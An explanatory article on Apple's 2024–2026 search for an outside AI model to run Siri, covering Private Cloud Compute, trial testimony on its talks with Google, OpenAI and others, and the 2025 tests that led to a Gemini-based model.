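# How Apple searched for an outside AI model and chose Google Gemini

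## Why did Apple need a model from another company?

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement on Google's blog (Google, 2026) that Apple had chosen Gemini as the foundation for the next generation of its own AI models. These models would run a more capable version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple devices. During its search, Apple had reportedly also tested models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

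Apple has not published the criteria it used or the results of its tests. Its official account consists of a few press releases, technical notes and interviews, plus some court testimony. Nearly everything else comes from unnamed sources, much of it reported by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. Other outlets repeated his stories, so a detail that appears on several websites may have only one source.

Siri dates from 2011, long before today's kind of AI. Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features built into its devices since 2024, includes tools that rewrite text, summarise notifications and edit photos. It runs on the Apple Foundation Models, which Apple made alone until the Google agreement. Apple was late to generative AI, arriving two years after ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025).

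### What a model is and where it runs

A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise documents and plan the steps of a task. It stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size and largely determines where it can run. At two bytes per parameter, a common format before compression, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes. A recent phone can only just run a model of that size, and only after engineers compress it further. At the same two bytes per parameter, a model with 150 billion parameters takes up about 300 gigabytes, so it has to run on servers.

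Training a large model from scratch is slow and expensive, so developers often start from an existing one. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples to adjust its parameters for a particular task. Apple fine-tuned its first models for tasks such as refining text and ranking notifications. A custom model is a version that a company trains or adapts for one customer, in this case Apple.

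In distillation, a large model answers many prompts, and a smaller model trains on those answers until its own come close. The small model picks up much of the large one's behaviour and costs far less to run, but it remains a separate model, a distinction lost in the common shorthand that Siri "runs on Gemini". Apple describes its 2026 models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) describes them as distilled from Gemini. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* likewise describes the server versions as Apple's models, refined with data from Google's.

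When a request is too hard for the phone, Apple Intelligence sends it to a server, and there a privacy problem arises. The server has to read the request in order to answer it. Techniques exist for computing on data that stays encrypted, but they could not yet cope with models of this size, as the security firm's review in Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) explained. Apple therefore built Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers designed so that neither Apple nor anyone else can keep or read the data. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's own technical description, a request passes through it like this:

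1. The device assembles the request, which consists of the prompt, the model it wants and the settings for running that model.
2. A load balancer, the machine that spreads work across the servers, offers a small group of servers that are probably free. It has no information about who is asking, so it cannot steer a particular person's request towards a server that an attacker controls.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and confirms that its software matches an entry in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
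4. The encrypted request travels through a relay, run by a third party, that hides the device's internet address.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. The servers have no general logging and no remote login for staff, and each restart destroys the keys to anything left on the disk.

These are Apple's claims about its own design, though outsiders can check a good part of them. Trail of Bits called the design "exceptional" but stressed that Apple's servers still need the data unencrypted. Because of this design, any outside model that did Siri's own work would have to run inside Apple's system, under software that Apple controls. At first that meant servers with Apple's own chips. In June 2026, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips but kept control of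 the software.

### Chatbot add-on and underlying model

Siri can use an outside model in two ways, and some coverage confuses the two. The model can be a chatbot add-on, which is a separate assistant that Siri can pass questions to under the other company's name. ChatGPT has had this role since 2024. An outside model can also be the underlying model, which does Siri's own work, and users may never learn who made it. In 2025, Apple was looking for an underlying model.

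For example, when Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence, it promised that users would be able to ask, "When is Mom's flight landing?"

Suppose the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" goes to the ChatGPT add-on, which is off by default and which the user must first have switched on. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the request goes straight to ChatGPT if the user asks for it by name. Otherwise, Siri judges whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer and, if so, asks permission to send the question. If the user agrees, OpenAI receives the words of the request, any document or photo the user chooses to attach, and some limited data such as the time zone, country, language and type of device. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on an approximate location. ChatGPT has no access to the user's email, so it cannot tell which flight the user means unless the user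 attaches the booking. It would do far better with a request that doesn't depend on personal information, such as one for a poem or a recipe.

The add-on's privacy terms also depend on whether the user signs in to a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's ordinary policies apply to users who sign in, and the company may log their requests and use them for training. For everyone else, OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on requests, and it may store them only if a law requires it.

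To answer the same question, the underlying model has to work out that "Mom" is a particular contact, that the details are probably in an email or a text message, and that the user means the trip now under way. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), a post on a long-running blog about Apple, explains that this is hard because the inbox may also hold messages about flights from 2019 or last December, and choosing among them takes a sort of common sense that the old Siri lacked. Siri then has to look up the flight's live status and report it correctly, because someone may be relying on the answer to drive to the airport. In the version that Apple (2026) eventually presented, the user sees only Siri. The index of the user's messages and the set of available app actions stay on the device, while the models run either there or on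 Private Cloud Compute.

A poor add-on spoils only occasional answers, and users can switch it off, but a poor underlying model spoils everything that depends on Siri understanding the request. Different companies can supply the two, and ChatGPT remained available as an add-on after Apple chose Google. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* tells users of the new Siri that they must now ask for ChatGPT explicitly.

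### The Siri that Apple promised in 2024

Answering the flight question was part of a group of features that Apple showed in June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference. With personal context, Siri would use the user's messages, mail and files, for instance to play a podcast that a friend had recommended even if the user didn't remember where the friend had mentioned it. Onscreen awareness would let a user looking at a friend's new address say, "Add this address to his contact card." Siri would also carry out hundreds of new actions in and across apps, such as sending the photos from Saturday's barbecue to a named person.

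Over the following months, Apple delivered other parts of the new Siri, including typed requests, a new design, better handling of follow-up questions and the ChatGPT add-on, but not the personal features. On 7 March 2025 the company confirmed the delay in a statement to several outlets, including Axios (*Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). "It's going to take us longer than we thought to deliver on these features," it said, adding that it expected to release them "in the coming year". Apple later confirmed that this meant 2026 (Tom's Guide, *Apple WWDC Interview*, 2025). The features reached the public in September 2026.

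The March statement gave no cause. Within a week, Gurman published an account of an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, the manager then running Siri, explained the decision to his staff. In *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, the software developer Willison (2025) highlighted the detail that the technology worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. The figure comes from a leak, and Apple has not published one of its own. Small error rates at each step of a request could explain a figure in that range. If a request needs four steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request succeeds only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). To reach 95% overall, each step would have to work nearly 99% of the time.

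Apple's on-record explanation came in June 2025 from Craig Federighi, its head of software. At that year's conference he said only that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). An interview in TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025) gave more detail. Apple had planned two versions of Siri's architecture, the way its parts fit together. Version one was working at the time of the 2024 conference, and Apple was confident of releasing it by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers spent months improving it across more apps and more kinds of search, but it never reached the quality customers would expect. In spring 2025 Apple gave up on releasing it and moved to version two, which extends the new design to all of Siri. Federighi said Apple was not starting over, since version one was "sort of half" of version two.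 Version two was already running inside the company, but not yet well enough for Apple to name a release date.

This account includes no claim that Apple's models were too weak. A better architecture could in principle have run on Apple's own models, and NDTV reported that Apple was developing such a version of Siri while it talked with outside companies. At the time of the delay, Daring Fireball argued that without the industry's excitement over AI, Apple would have announced Apple Intelligence a year later, when it was closer to ready. On that view, the problem was at least partly that Apple announced it too early.

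The evidence linking the delay to the need for an outside model therefore comes mainly from unnamed sources. Three weeks after Federighi spoke, a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times said Apple was considering using models from Anthropic or OpenAI for Siri, which would sideline its own models. Apple came closest to confirming this in the January 2026 statement, where it called Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models.

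### New managers and an unsettled models team

By then Apple had taken Siri away from John Giannandrea, a former Google executive who had joined in 2018 to run its AI work and took over Siri soon afterwards. In March 2025 Apple gave Siri to Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro headset and now reported to Federighi. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Shuffles AI Executive Ranks in Bid to Turn Around Siri*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, cited unnamed people who said that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to turn AI work into products. Apple told its employees about the change but declined to comment publicly. The same story reported that Siri had engineering and quality problems long before Giannandrea arrived, and that several executives had already run it. About a month later, Fortune reported, Apple was preparing to take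 its robotics project away from Giannandrea as well.

Until the move in March 2025, Giannandrea was responsible for both Siri and Apple's models. Afterwards he still oversaw the models, but Rockwell and Federighi had to make Siri work and had less reason to insist that its model came from Apple. The Decoder named these two as the people pressing for an outside model. According to Bloomberg's sources, Rockwell had also criticised Siri inside the company for years and had pitched senior executives on ideas for overhauling it.

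On 1 December 2025 Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire the following spring. Amar Subramanya became vice president of AI under Federighi, in charge of the Apple Foundation Models. He had spent 16 years at Google, where he led engineering for the Gemini assistant, and then worked briefly at Microsoft. The change put Siri and the models back under one senior executive, a month before Apple and Google announced their agreement.

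Apple was also losing people who built its models. In July 2025, Gurman (2025), in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree*, reported from unnamed people that Ruoming Pang, the head of the Apple Foundation Models team, was leaving for Meta. Tom Gunter, a senior specialist in language models, had already left. 9to5Mac (2025), relaying an earlier report by Gurman, described low morale in the team, where some felt they were being blamed for Apple's slow progress. Meta and OpenAI were also reportedly offering packages of up to $40 million a year, far more than Apple usually paid for such work. The group behind MLX, Apple's open-source machine learning software, nearly resigned together before Apple made counteroffers.

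Some of this trouble was a result of the search rather than a reason for it. Pang's departure became public a week after the news that Apple was considering outside models, and NDTV reported that those discussions had hurt the team's morale. The trouble may still have influenced the outcome, since each departure made it harder for Apple to fall back on its own models if the negotiations failed.

### Eight times the size

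The most widely repeated sign of Apple's weakness is how much smaller its model was than Google's. In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* reported that the Gemini model intended for Siri had 1.2 trillion parameters. Android Authority, citing Bloomberg, compared this with 150 billion for the cloud model Apple was then using. If both figures are right, Google's model was eight times as large. Both come from unnamed sources, and the two companies gave no sizes in their joint statement.

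Given similar training methods and enough data, larger models generally contain more knowledge and handle complicated requests better. A model eight times the size also costs much more to train, so Google had evidently spent on a scale that Apple had not. But the ratio does not measure how much better the larger model would be at Siri's tasks.

Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. For example, Apple says a model in its 2026 range for its newest devices has 20 billion parameters but activates only 1 to 4 billion of them, depending on the request. The total indicates how much the model can store, while the active count is a better guide to how much computing each word of an answer requires. The 1.2 trillion figure for the Gemini model is a total, so it doesn't show how many parameters the model would use for any one question.

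Training matters as well. Apple's smallest model stayed at 3 billion parameters between 2025 and 2026, but in side-by-side comparisons Apple's graders preferred the new version's answers on 45.6% of prompts and the old version's on 23.3%. The margin was much wider for the main server model, at 64.7% to 8.7%, although Apple did not say whether that model had grown. Apple built the new generation with Google's help, so it is unclear from these results what it would have achieved alone. The graders compared Apple's models only with one another, so the percentages do not measure how they perform against Gemini, Claude or OpenAI's models.

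## Which companies did Apple talk to before the 2025 tests, and about what?

Apple had been talking to outside AI companies for more than a year before it looked for a new underlying model for Siri. Most of the talks were about a chatbot add-on, and others were about search in Apple's Safari browser. Apple also reportedly considered buying two companies. None of the known contacts from this period were clearly about an underlying model.

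Many details of Apple's talks are on record because of a government lawsuit against Google. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and in spring 2025 he held a second trial to decide on remedies. Government lawyers argued that Google could extend its dominance to AI, so they questioned executives about AI deals and submitted the executives' emails as evidence.

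| Company | Period | Subject | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Spring 2024 | Chatbot add-on | Emails, sworn testimony |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Chatbot add-on, agreed | Apple's announcement, sworn testimony |
| Google | From February 2025 | Chatbot add-on, possibly more | Sworn testimony |
| Anthropic, Perplexity, DeepSeek, xAI | By May 2025 | Chatbot add-on | Sworn testimony |
| Perplexity | By May 2025 | Search in Safari | Sworn testimony |
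| Perplexity, Mistral | By November 2025 | Purchase of the company | Gurman's reporting |

### The Gemini talks of March 2024

The first report of the talks came three months before Apple introduced Apple Intelligence. Citing unnamed people, Bloomberg's *Apple Is in Talks to Let Google Gemini Power iPhone AI Features* (2024) described active negotiations with Google to license Gemini for some of that year's new iPhone features. Apple had also held discussions with OpenAI. According to Rappler's summary of the story, Apple planned to use its own models for other new features and wanted a partner for generative ones, such as creating images. Reuters' *Apple in talks to let Google's Gemini power iPhone AI features* (2024) noted that the companies had not yet settled the terms, the branding or how Gemini would work on the phone.

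The emails suggest an add-on rather than an underlying model, while the press reports alone fit either because the branding was undecided. On the evening of 17 March, shortly before Bloomberg's story appeared, Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, sent a short list of terms to Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer. Two terms are legible in the public version of their exchange, Cue and Schindler's *Apple Google AI Terms* (2024). The agreement would be non-exclusive, so Apple could also use its own models and other companies'. Apple alone would control the user experience, including how people signed up and subscribed, which points to an add-on because users would have no reason to sign up for an underlying model.

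Schindler replied two days later that Google was working through the points and had a few technical issues to check. He suggested meeting in person the following week. Product and engineering teams from the two companies were already in contact.

### What Google wanted in return

Google sent its own proposal on 30 April. Neal Pancholi, who handled partnerships for Google Search, emailed it to Adrian Perica and Steve Smith at Apple, and Perica forwarded it to Cue. The public version, Perica and Pancholi's *discussion materials for 4-30* (2024), omits most of the terms, including the length of the contract, but two conditions remain:

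- When Apple first brought outside generative AI services to its devices, it would promote Gemini for every use that gave multimodal responses, meaning ones that can combine text with images or other media.
- Wherever Apple chose to use an outside AI service and Gemini could respond to the prompt, Apple would refer the user to Gemini.

The second condition left Apple free to answer with its own models. But if Apple wanted to pass a Siri request to an outside chatbot, it would have had to use Gemini for anything Gemini could handle, such as suggesting a recipe, and could have sent ChatGPT only the rest. That is hard to reconcile with Cue's request six weeks earlier for the freedom to use other companies' models.

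The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) outlines some of the financial terms. It is one side's filing, though it cites testimony and exhibits for each point. According to the filing, the April discussions included default status for Gemini. Apple asked for a share of Gemini's revenue, and Google countered with a share of net revenue and a share of subscription revenue that would shrink over time. The public version omits the percentages. Google would thus have paid Apple for bringing it users and subscribers, as it does under the search agreement.

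Google made a similar deal with Samsung. Under a three-year agreement that began in January 2025, Google pays Samsung a fee for each qualifying phone, a share of Gemini's revenue, and fixed monthly sums that depend on how much people use Gemini. To qualify, a phone must come with the Gemini app and open it by default when the user holds down the power button or says the wake phrase. The two visible conditions in the Apple proposal had much the same aim of getting people to use Gemini under Google's own name.

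### Why ChatGPT became the add-on

Cue testified on 7 May 2025 that Apple had held a "bake-off" between Google and OpenAI before choosing ChatGPT. Reports later used the same word for Apple's separate 2025 tests of underlying models. *Apple Hits Google's Battleship*, by the technology writer Siegler, quotes Cue's testimony that Google's term sheet had "a lot of things Apple wouldn't agree to", and that Apple had not agreed to them with OpenAI either.

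Cue did not identify those conditions in his published remarks. The referral clause is the most likely of the publicly known conditions, because Apple's agreement with OpenAI permits what that clause would have restricted. Cue testified that Apple may add other AI providers alongside ChatGPT, and The Decoder reported that this includes Apple's own AI. The disputed conditions may also have involved money or the length of the contract, which are not disclosed in the public documents.

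OpenAI had strong reasons to accept Apple's terms. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that the company was "existentially worried" about being locked out by Google and Apple. He believed that talks with Android phone makers had stalled because the makers thought OpenAI couldn't pay as much as Google. The Apple agreement let OpenAI reach people through Siri. In return, Apple received revenue-share payments, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google also wanted Apple's users, but it could already reach phone owners through Android.

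None of this testimony includes test scores, so Apple's choice of ChatGPT is weak evidence that it considered OpenAI's model the best. ChatGPT was also far better known, which matters much more for an add-on than for an underlying model. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 it had about 85% of the US market for such products, against 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude.

### Apple's return to Google in 2025

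Google and Apple held further talks after the loss. On 30 April 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, testified that he had discussed Gemini with Tim Cook during 2024. He hoped for an agreement by the middle of 2025 to include Gemini in Apple Intelligence, according to Godoy's Reuters report, *Google hopes to reach Gemini deal with Apple this year*. According to the trial record cited by the U.S. Department of Justice, Cook had told Pichai that Apple planned to offer more AI providers that year, and Pancholi testified that Apple had reopened the discussions on 5 February 2025. By 7 February the companies were holding weekly technical meetings. Apple wanted to move quickly so that the integration would be ready for its autumn devices.

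The deal under discussion seems to have been for Gemini to be an add-on, like ChatGPT. Nick Fox, another Google executive, testified that Google was interested in an integration of the type OpenAI had. Android Authority's *iPhone users could see Gemini integration this year, Google CEO hints* (2025) described Gemini as a future built-in option, and recalled that Apple executives had expressed hope for this in June 2024. The phrase "within Apple Intelligence" could suggest that Gemini would do Siri's own work, and the government's filing described the hoped-for deal as one to "power" Apple Intelligence, but the court used the same verb for ChatGPT, which was only an add-on.

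The talks may have gone further than that. An internal Google slide deck covered distribution of the Gemini app and what the government called "deeper Gemini-Apple integration". The filing contains no explanation of that phrase. Still, Apple reopened the talks a month before it announced Siri's delay, so Pichai's testimony is poor evidence that Google was already ahead in a contest to supply Siri's underlying model. The companies had announced no add-on deal by mid-2025, and the agreement they announced in January 2026 was a different kind of deal.

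### Anthropic, Perplexity, DeepSeek and xAI

In his May testimony, Cue mentioned Anthropic, Perplexity, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, in addition to Google and OpenAI. *Apple working to move to AI search in browser amid Google fallout*, a Bloomberg story carried by Indianapolis Business Journal, reports that Apple had "looked at" them as possible add-ons to Siri, like ChatGPT.

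That wording leaves unclear how far each contact went. Verdict reported that Apple had held discussions with DeepSeek and xAI, which is a stronger claim than that it had looked at their products. Apple could have examined DeepSeek's model without speaking to the company, because anyone can download it. Siegler recalled separate reports of a possible partnership with Anthropic on coding, which would have involved tools for programmers rather than Siri. Published accounts of Cue's testimony do not list Meta, which makes the Llama models, among the candidates.

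### AI search in Safari

Cue's testimony drew the most attention for his remarks about Safari. He said Apple was "actively looking at" adding AI search to the browser and expected to eventually offer companies such as OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic as choices. These would be alternatives to Google's search engine, so they did not directly affect which model ran Siri.

Cue explained to the court how an AI search service works. A search index finds perhaps ten relevant pages, much as an ordinary search engine does, and a model then reads those pages and writes an answer from them. The quality of the answer therefore depends on the index as well as the model. A company can offer AI search without training a large model from scratch. Perplexity, for example, adapts models that others have published, including Meta's and DeepSeek's.

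Of the three companies, Cue specifically confirmed discussions only with Perplexity, according to the Bloomberg passages in Daring Fireball's *Eddy Cue, on the Stand in U.S. v. Google Trial*. TechSpot reported that Apple discussed Safari with all three. Cue expected Apple to add AI services to the browser's list of search engines, but said "they probably won't be the default". Courthouse News' *Apple exec testifies AI may replace iPhones in 10 years* (2025) quoted his reason: "To date, they're just not good enough."

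Apple had a financial interest in this part of the testimony. Cue was a witness for Google at a trial that could have ended the payments Apple receives for making Google the default, and he admitted to losing sleep over that prospect. His account of strong new competitors made such a drastic remedy look less necessary. Daring Fireball thought Cue's remarks were true but also saw how well they supported the case against that remedy. At least one remark was disputed. Cue said searches in Safari had fallen the previous month for the first time in 22 years, while Google said total queries from Apple devices were still growing. Both could be correct, since people on Apple devices can also search through Google's app.

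### Perplexity and Mistral as possible purchases

Apple also considered buying Perplexity, according to Gurman, who discussed his earlier reporting on a technology talk show, summarised in TBPN's *Mark Gurman on Apple's secret Gemini deal, Siri's brand damage* (2025). He said Apple's interest was real and that the story had not come from Perplexity. Apple feared that the antitrust case would end its search agreement with Google, and Perplexity offered a ready-made replacement on which Apple could sell advertising. The purchase became less urgent once it was clear that the court would not immediately end the agreement, because Apple then had time to build its own AI search.

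Buying Perplexity overlapped with the 2025 tests but addressed a different problem. Apple would have gained a search product and the people who built it, but not an independent replacement for the Apple Foundation Models, because Perplexity relied on other companies' models. The purchase would also have been large by Apple's standards. Perplexity was worth about $9 billion in December 2024, three times what Apple paid in 2014 for the headphone maker Beats, Apple's largest acquisition.

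Gurman said Apple had also looked at Mistral, a European developer of large language models, but he considered a purchase unlikely because of regulatory friction with the European Union. TBPN's summary gives no reason for Apple's interest and does not connect the idea with Siri, though Mistral could in principle have supplied a model for it.

### The terms Apple brought to the search

Cue insisted on a non-exclusive agreement, and Apple got one from OpenAI. Apple also planned to offer several AI services in Safari without making any of them the default, and it expected to control what users saw and how they signed up. Any company hoping to supply Siri's underlying model could expect Apple to ask for the same freedom to use competing models, including Apple's own.

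In exchange for an add-on, Apple could offer access to people who might become ChatGPT or Gemini subscribers, which cost it little. That was enough for OpenAI to accept a place in Siri, and for Google to offer Apple a share of its revenue. The supplier of an underlying model would gain few subscribers because its work would appear under Apple's name, so it had good reason to ask Apple for money instead.

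## How did Apple test the outside models in 2025?

Apple tested outside models for Siri between the spring and autumn of 2025. It first compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with its own models, and later tried a version of Gemini that Google made for it. Apple and Google have confirmed very little of this. Their joint statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), mentions only a "careful evaluation". The rest comes mainly from Gurman's unnamed sources, so most of the dates are when the news appeared, somewhat after the events themselves.

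### From the first trials to a custom Gemini

Until 2025, Siri's engineers had to build with Apple's own models. That spring The Information, a technology news site, reported that Federighi had dropped this rule. According to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi's leadership has already resulted in this major Siri pivot*, he told the engineers to do whatever it took to build the best features, even if that meant using open-source models from other companies. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026) adds that, around the time Rockwell took over Siri, Federighi told teams to evaluate integrating outside models more deeply.

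Apple's own work continued, with mixed results. At the start of June, Gurman reported concerns that Apple's in-house chatbot tended to hallucinate, or state false things as fact, according to MacRumors' *Apple's ChatGPT Rival Moves Forward, But Siri's Future Still Uncertain* (2025).

Rockwell asked his team to test whether Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini handled basic requests better than Apple's models, according to Apple World Today's *Apple may partner with OpenAI or Anthropic*. After several rounds, he and other executives judged Anthropic's technology "most promising for Siri's needs", according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2025). Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate development, opened talks with Anthropic about using Claude only after that, so the first rounds probably used models that Anthropic already offered rather than one adapted for Apple.

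By 30 June Apple had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to train custom versions of their models that could run on Apple's cloud servers for testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025). All three companies declined to comment, Quartz reported. The search covered only Siri. Smaller features, such as email summaries, would stay on Apple's models, according to The Decoder's *Apple weighs abandoning its own AI for Siri*.

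In mid-August, Claude was still the main outside candidate. AppleInsider reported that Apple was testing it for Siri's core and had also experimented with ChatGPT and Gemini. On 22 August, Bloomberg reported that Apple had recently approached Google about a custom model for the new Siri, and that Google had started training one that could run on Apple's servers (Bloomberg Law's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025)). Apple had already tried Gemini by June, so the new development was the custom model. Anthropic's financial terms had led Apple to widen its search, according to another passage quoted by Reece. Apple was still weeks away from choosing between its own models and a partner's, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Apple in talks to use Google's Gemini AI to power revamped Siri* (2025).

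Bloomberg reported on 3 September that Apple and Google had formally agreed that week on terms for Apple to "evaluate and test" a Google model (carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). A judge had ruled on 2 September that Google could keep paying Apple under their search agreement, but it is unclear whether the testing agreement came before or after the ruling. Google had already delivered the model, and engineers from both companies were fine-tuning it. The report came twelve days after the first news that Google was training the model. Training may have begun well before that August story, but the short interval suggests that Google adapted an existing Gemini model rather than training a new one from scratch.

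The Gemini plan was public more than two months before Bloomberg's November stories about the price and the 1.2 trillion parameters. Gurman began his account of the plan on 2 November with "As I've reported a few times now", in a newsletter quoted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Suggests That Next-Gen Siri Will Be Powered by a White-Label Version* (2025). The plan had advanced since September, when Apple was testing Google's model and had not ruled out Claude. On 5 November, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Google were finalising an agreement after "an extensive evaluation period".

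OpenAI had probably dropped out of the tests by the end of the summer, though reports differ. 9to5Mac's *Google closer to powering new Siri and Apple's AI search tool* listed its models among those still being tested on 3 September. The Bloomberg story on which that article was based mentions only Claude and Apple's own models as remaining alternatives to Gemini, and Gurman's November newsletter describes a contest between Anthropic and Google.

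### The planner and the summariser

The old Siri handles a request with a chain of small models, each trained for one task. According to MacRumors' *Why Apple's iOS 26.4 Siri Upgrade Will Be Bigger Than Originally Promised* (2026), Siri first determines what the user wants, then extracts details such as a name or a time, and then calls an app to carry out the request. A request that doesn't fit an expected pattern can fail at any step.

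According to Bloomberg's September story, Apple was rebuilding Siri around three components. The planner interprets what the user says or types and decides how to respond. The search system searches the web or the user's data. The summariser turns the results into an answer. Apple intended to use its own models to search personal data, so the outside models were candidates for the planner and the summariser.

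One request that the delayed Siri was supposed to handle shows how the two jobs differ. PhoneArena's *After "ugly" delays push back important new features for Siri* gives it as "What time am I supposed to pick up my mom from the airport?" Suppose the user's mom has texted to ask for a lift at six on Friday, an airline email shows her flight landing at 5:25, and the flight is now running 50 minutes late.

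The planner has to see that the answer depends on both the arrangement with Mom and the flight. It might proceed like this:

1. It asks the search system for recent messages and emails about Mom's trip.
2. It takes the flight number and date from the results and requests the live arrival time.
3. It checks that it has enough information and passes everything to the summariser.

Accuracy matters at each step because an early mistake carries through to the end. If the planner picks the flight from last December, even a perfect summariser will give the wrong time. The planner also has to reliably choose the right action in an app and supply each detail in the form the app accepts. A chatbot can word the same sentence in many acceptable ways, but a flight lookup with the wrong date fails or returns the wrong flight. Mistakes are worse when the user asks Siri to take an action, since it might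 send a message to the wrong person.

The planner is also harder to make fast. It can't look up the flight until it has the flight number, so it has to run several times in sequence. If each run takes half a second, three runs add a second and a half before the summariser can start, on top of the time for the searches.

The summariser then receives the text message, the email and the live status, which disagree: Mom asked for six o'clock, but the plane now lands at 6:15. A good answer would mention the delay and suggest arriving later. A weak summariser might repeat "six o'clock" from the message, which would sound just as confident. The summariser has to stay faithful to the sources and use some judgement about which is most up to date, but it doesn't have to use apps. Speed is also less of a problem, because Siri can show the first words while the model is still writing the rest.

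Cost is more likely to be the problem for the summariser. It may have to read several web pages or long emails to write two sentences, and the computing required grows with the amount of text. The model was to run on Apple's own Private Cloud Compute servers, so Apple would pay for the computing as well as any fee to the supplier. If there were a billion requests a day, for example, a tenth of a cent per request would come to $365 million a year. A slightly better model that needs twice the computing could therefore be a poor choice for this role.

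Because the roles are separate, Apple could have given them to different companies. In early September it was leaning towards Gemini for the summariser but was still considering Gemini, Claude and its own models for the planner. By 5 November Gemini was to do both, according to the Bloomberg passages quoted by John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, so Apple evidently chose the planner's model in those two months. It is unclear from the reports whether Gemini did better than Claude as the planner or was merely good enough.

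Bloomberg reported that Apple would avoid processing customers' information with outside technology by using its own models for personal searches. That can be true of the search, but in the airport example the summariser also needs at least the relevant facts from Mom's message. In such cases, either an Apple model has to write the answer or Gemini has to receive some personal information. If Gemini receives it, the privacy protection would come from Apple's control of the servers.

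### Linwood and Glenwood

In August, Gurman wrote that Apple was developing two versions of the new Siri at once. One was "dubbed Linwood" and ran on Apple's models, and the other, Glenwood, ran on outside technology. 9to5Mac's *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI 'bake-off' underway* quotes the passage. Rockwell oversaw both versions. Later accounts often confuse the two code names.

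In November Bloomberg used the names differently. Glenwood was still the effort to fix Siri with an outside model, but Linwood was now the new assistant itself, according to the extract in MacDailyNews' *Apple to use Google Gemini model for new Siri* (2025). Gizmodo's *Apple Will Reportedly Rent Siri a New Brain from Google* also used Linwood for the Google-powered Siri, which matches Bloomberg's November wording but contradicts the August definition. The Decoder said the new Siri was called "Glenwood" internally and "Linwood" was the code name for marketing it, which matches neither the August nor the November usage.

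Bloomberg's September story suggests how the meaning shifted. It describes Linwood as a technology overhaul for Siri and Glenwood as a project to consider powering that Siri with outside models. Linwood may have been the rebuilt assistant all along, with Apple's models as the default, and Glenwood may have been the attempt to replace them with another company's model. If so, Apple was building one assistant that could use different models, and "two versions of Siri" overstates the difference. This would also have made the tests fairer, because engineers could change only the model. But no published account describes the setup in enough detail to confirm it.

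Siegler observed that Apple seemed to be running two contests at once, one between its own models and the outside ones, and another among the outside ones. More is known about the second. There are reasons to doubt that Apple's models competed on equal terms in the first. MacRumors reported that some members of the models team complained of too little guidance on how Siri would use their work, which made it harder to compete. They also felt that others were blaming them for problems with optimisation (making a model run well on a device), which was the software group's responsibility.

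In August, Apple also reportedly began testing a trillion-parameter model of its own, close to the reported size of Google's. No results for that model have appeared, so the June finding that Claude suited Siri better than Apple's technology may apply only to Apple's earlier, smaller models.

### Was Claude better than Gemini?

Between June and November, Gurman gave several accounts of how the outside models compared. He gave the last in a TBPN interview on 3 November, which TBPN Digest's *Mark Gurman on Apple's secret Gemini deal* (2025) summarises.

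| Date in 2025 | Models compared | Reported result | Published form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Apple's own | Claude "most promising for Siri's needs" | Bloomberg story, quoted by Reece |
| 3 September | Claude, Gemini | Claude ahead in quality | Bloomberg story, carried by Advisor Perspectives |
| 2 November | Claude, Gemini | Anthropic "offered a better model" | Gurman's newsletter, quoted by Daring Fireball |
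| 3 November | Claude, Gemini | Roughly equal in quality | Summary of the interview by TBPN Digest |

All four findings come through one reporter, and some may describe the same tests, so they are not independent. The September story placed Claude's lead before Apple asked Google to create a model for Siri. It may have been repeating the June result, and it is not evidence that Claude beat the custom Gemini model that had just arrived.

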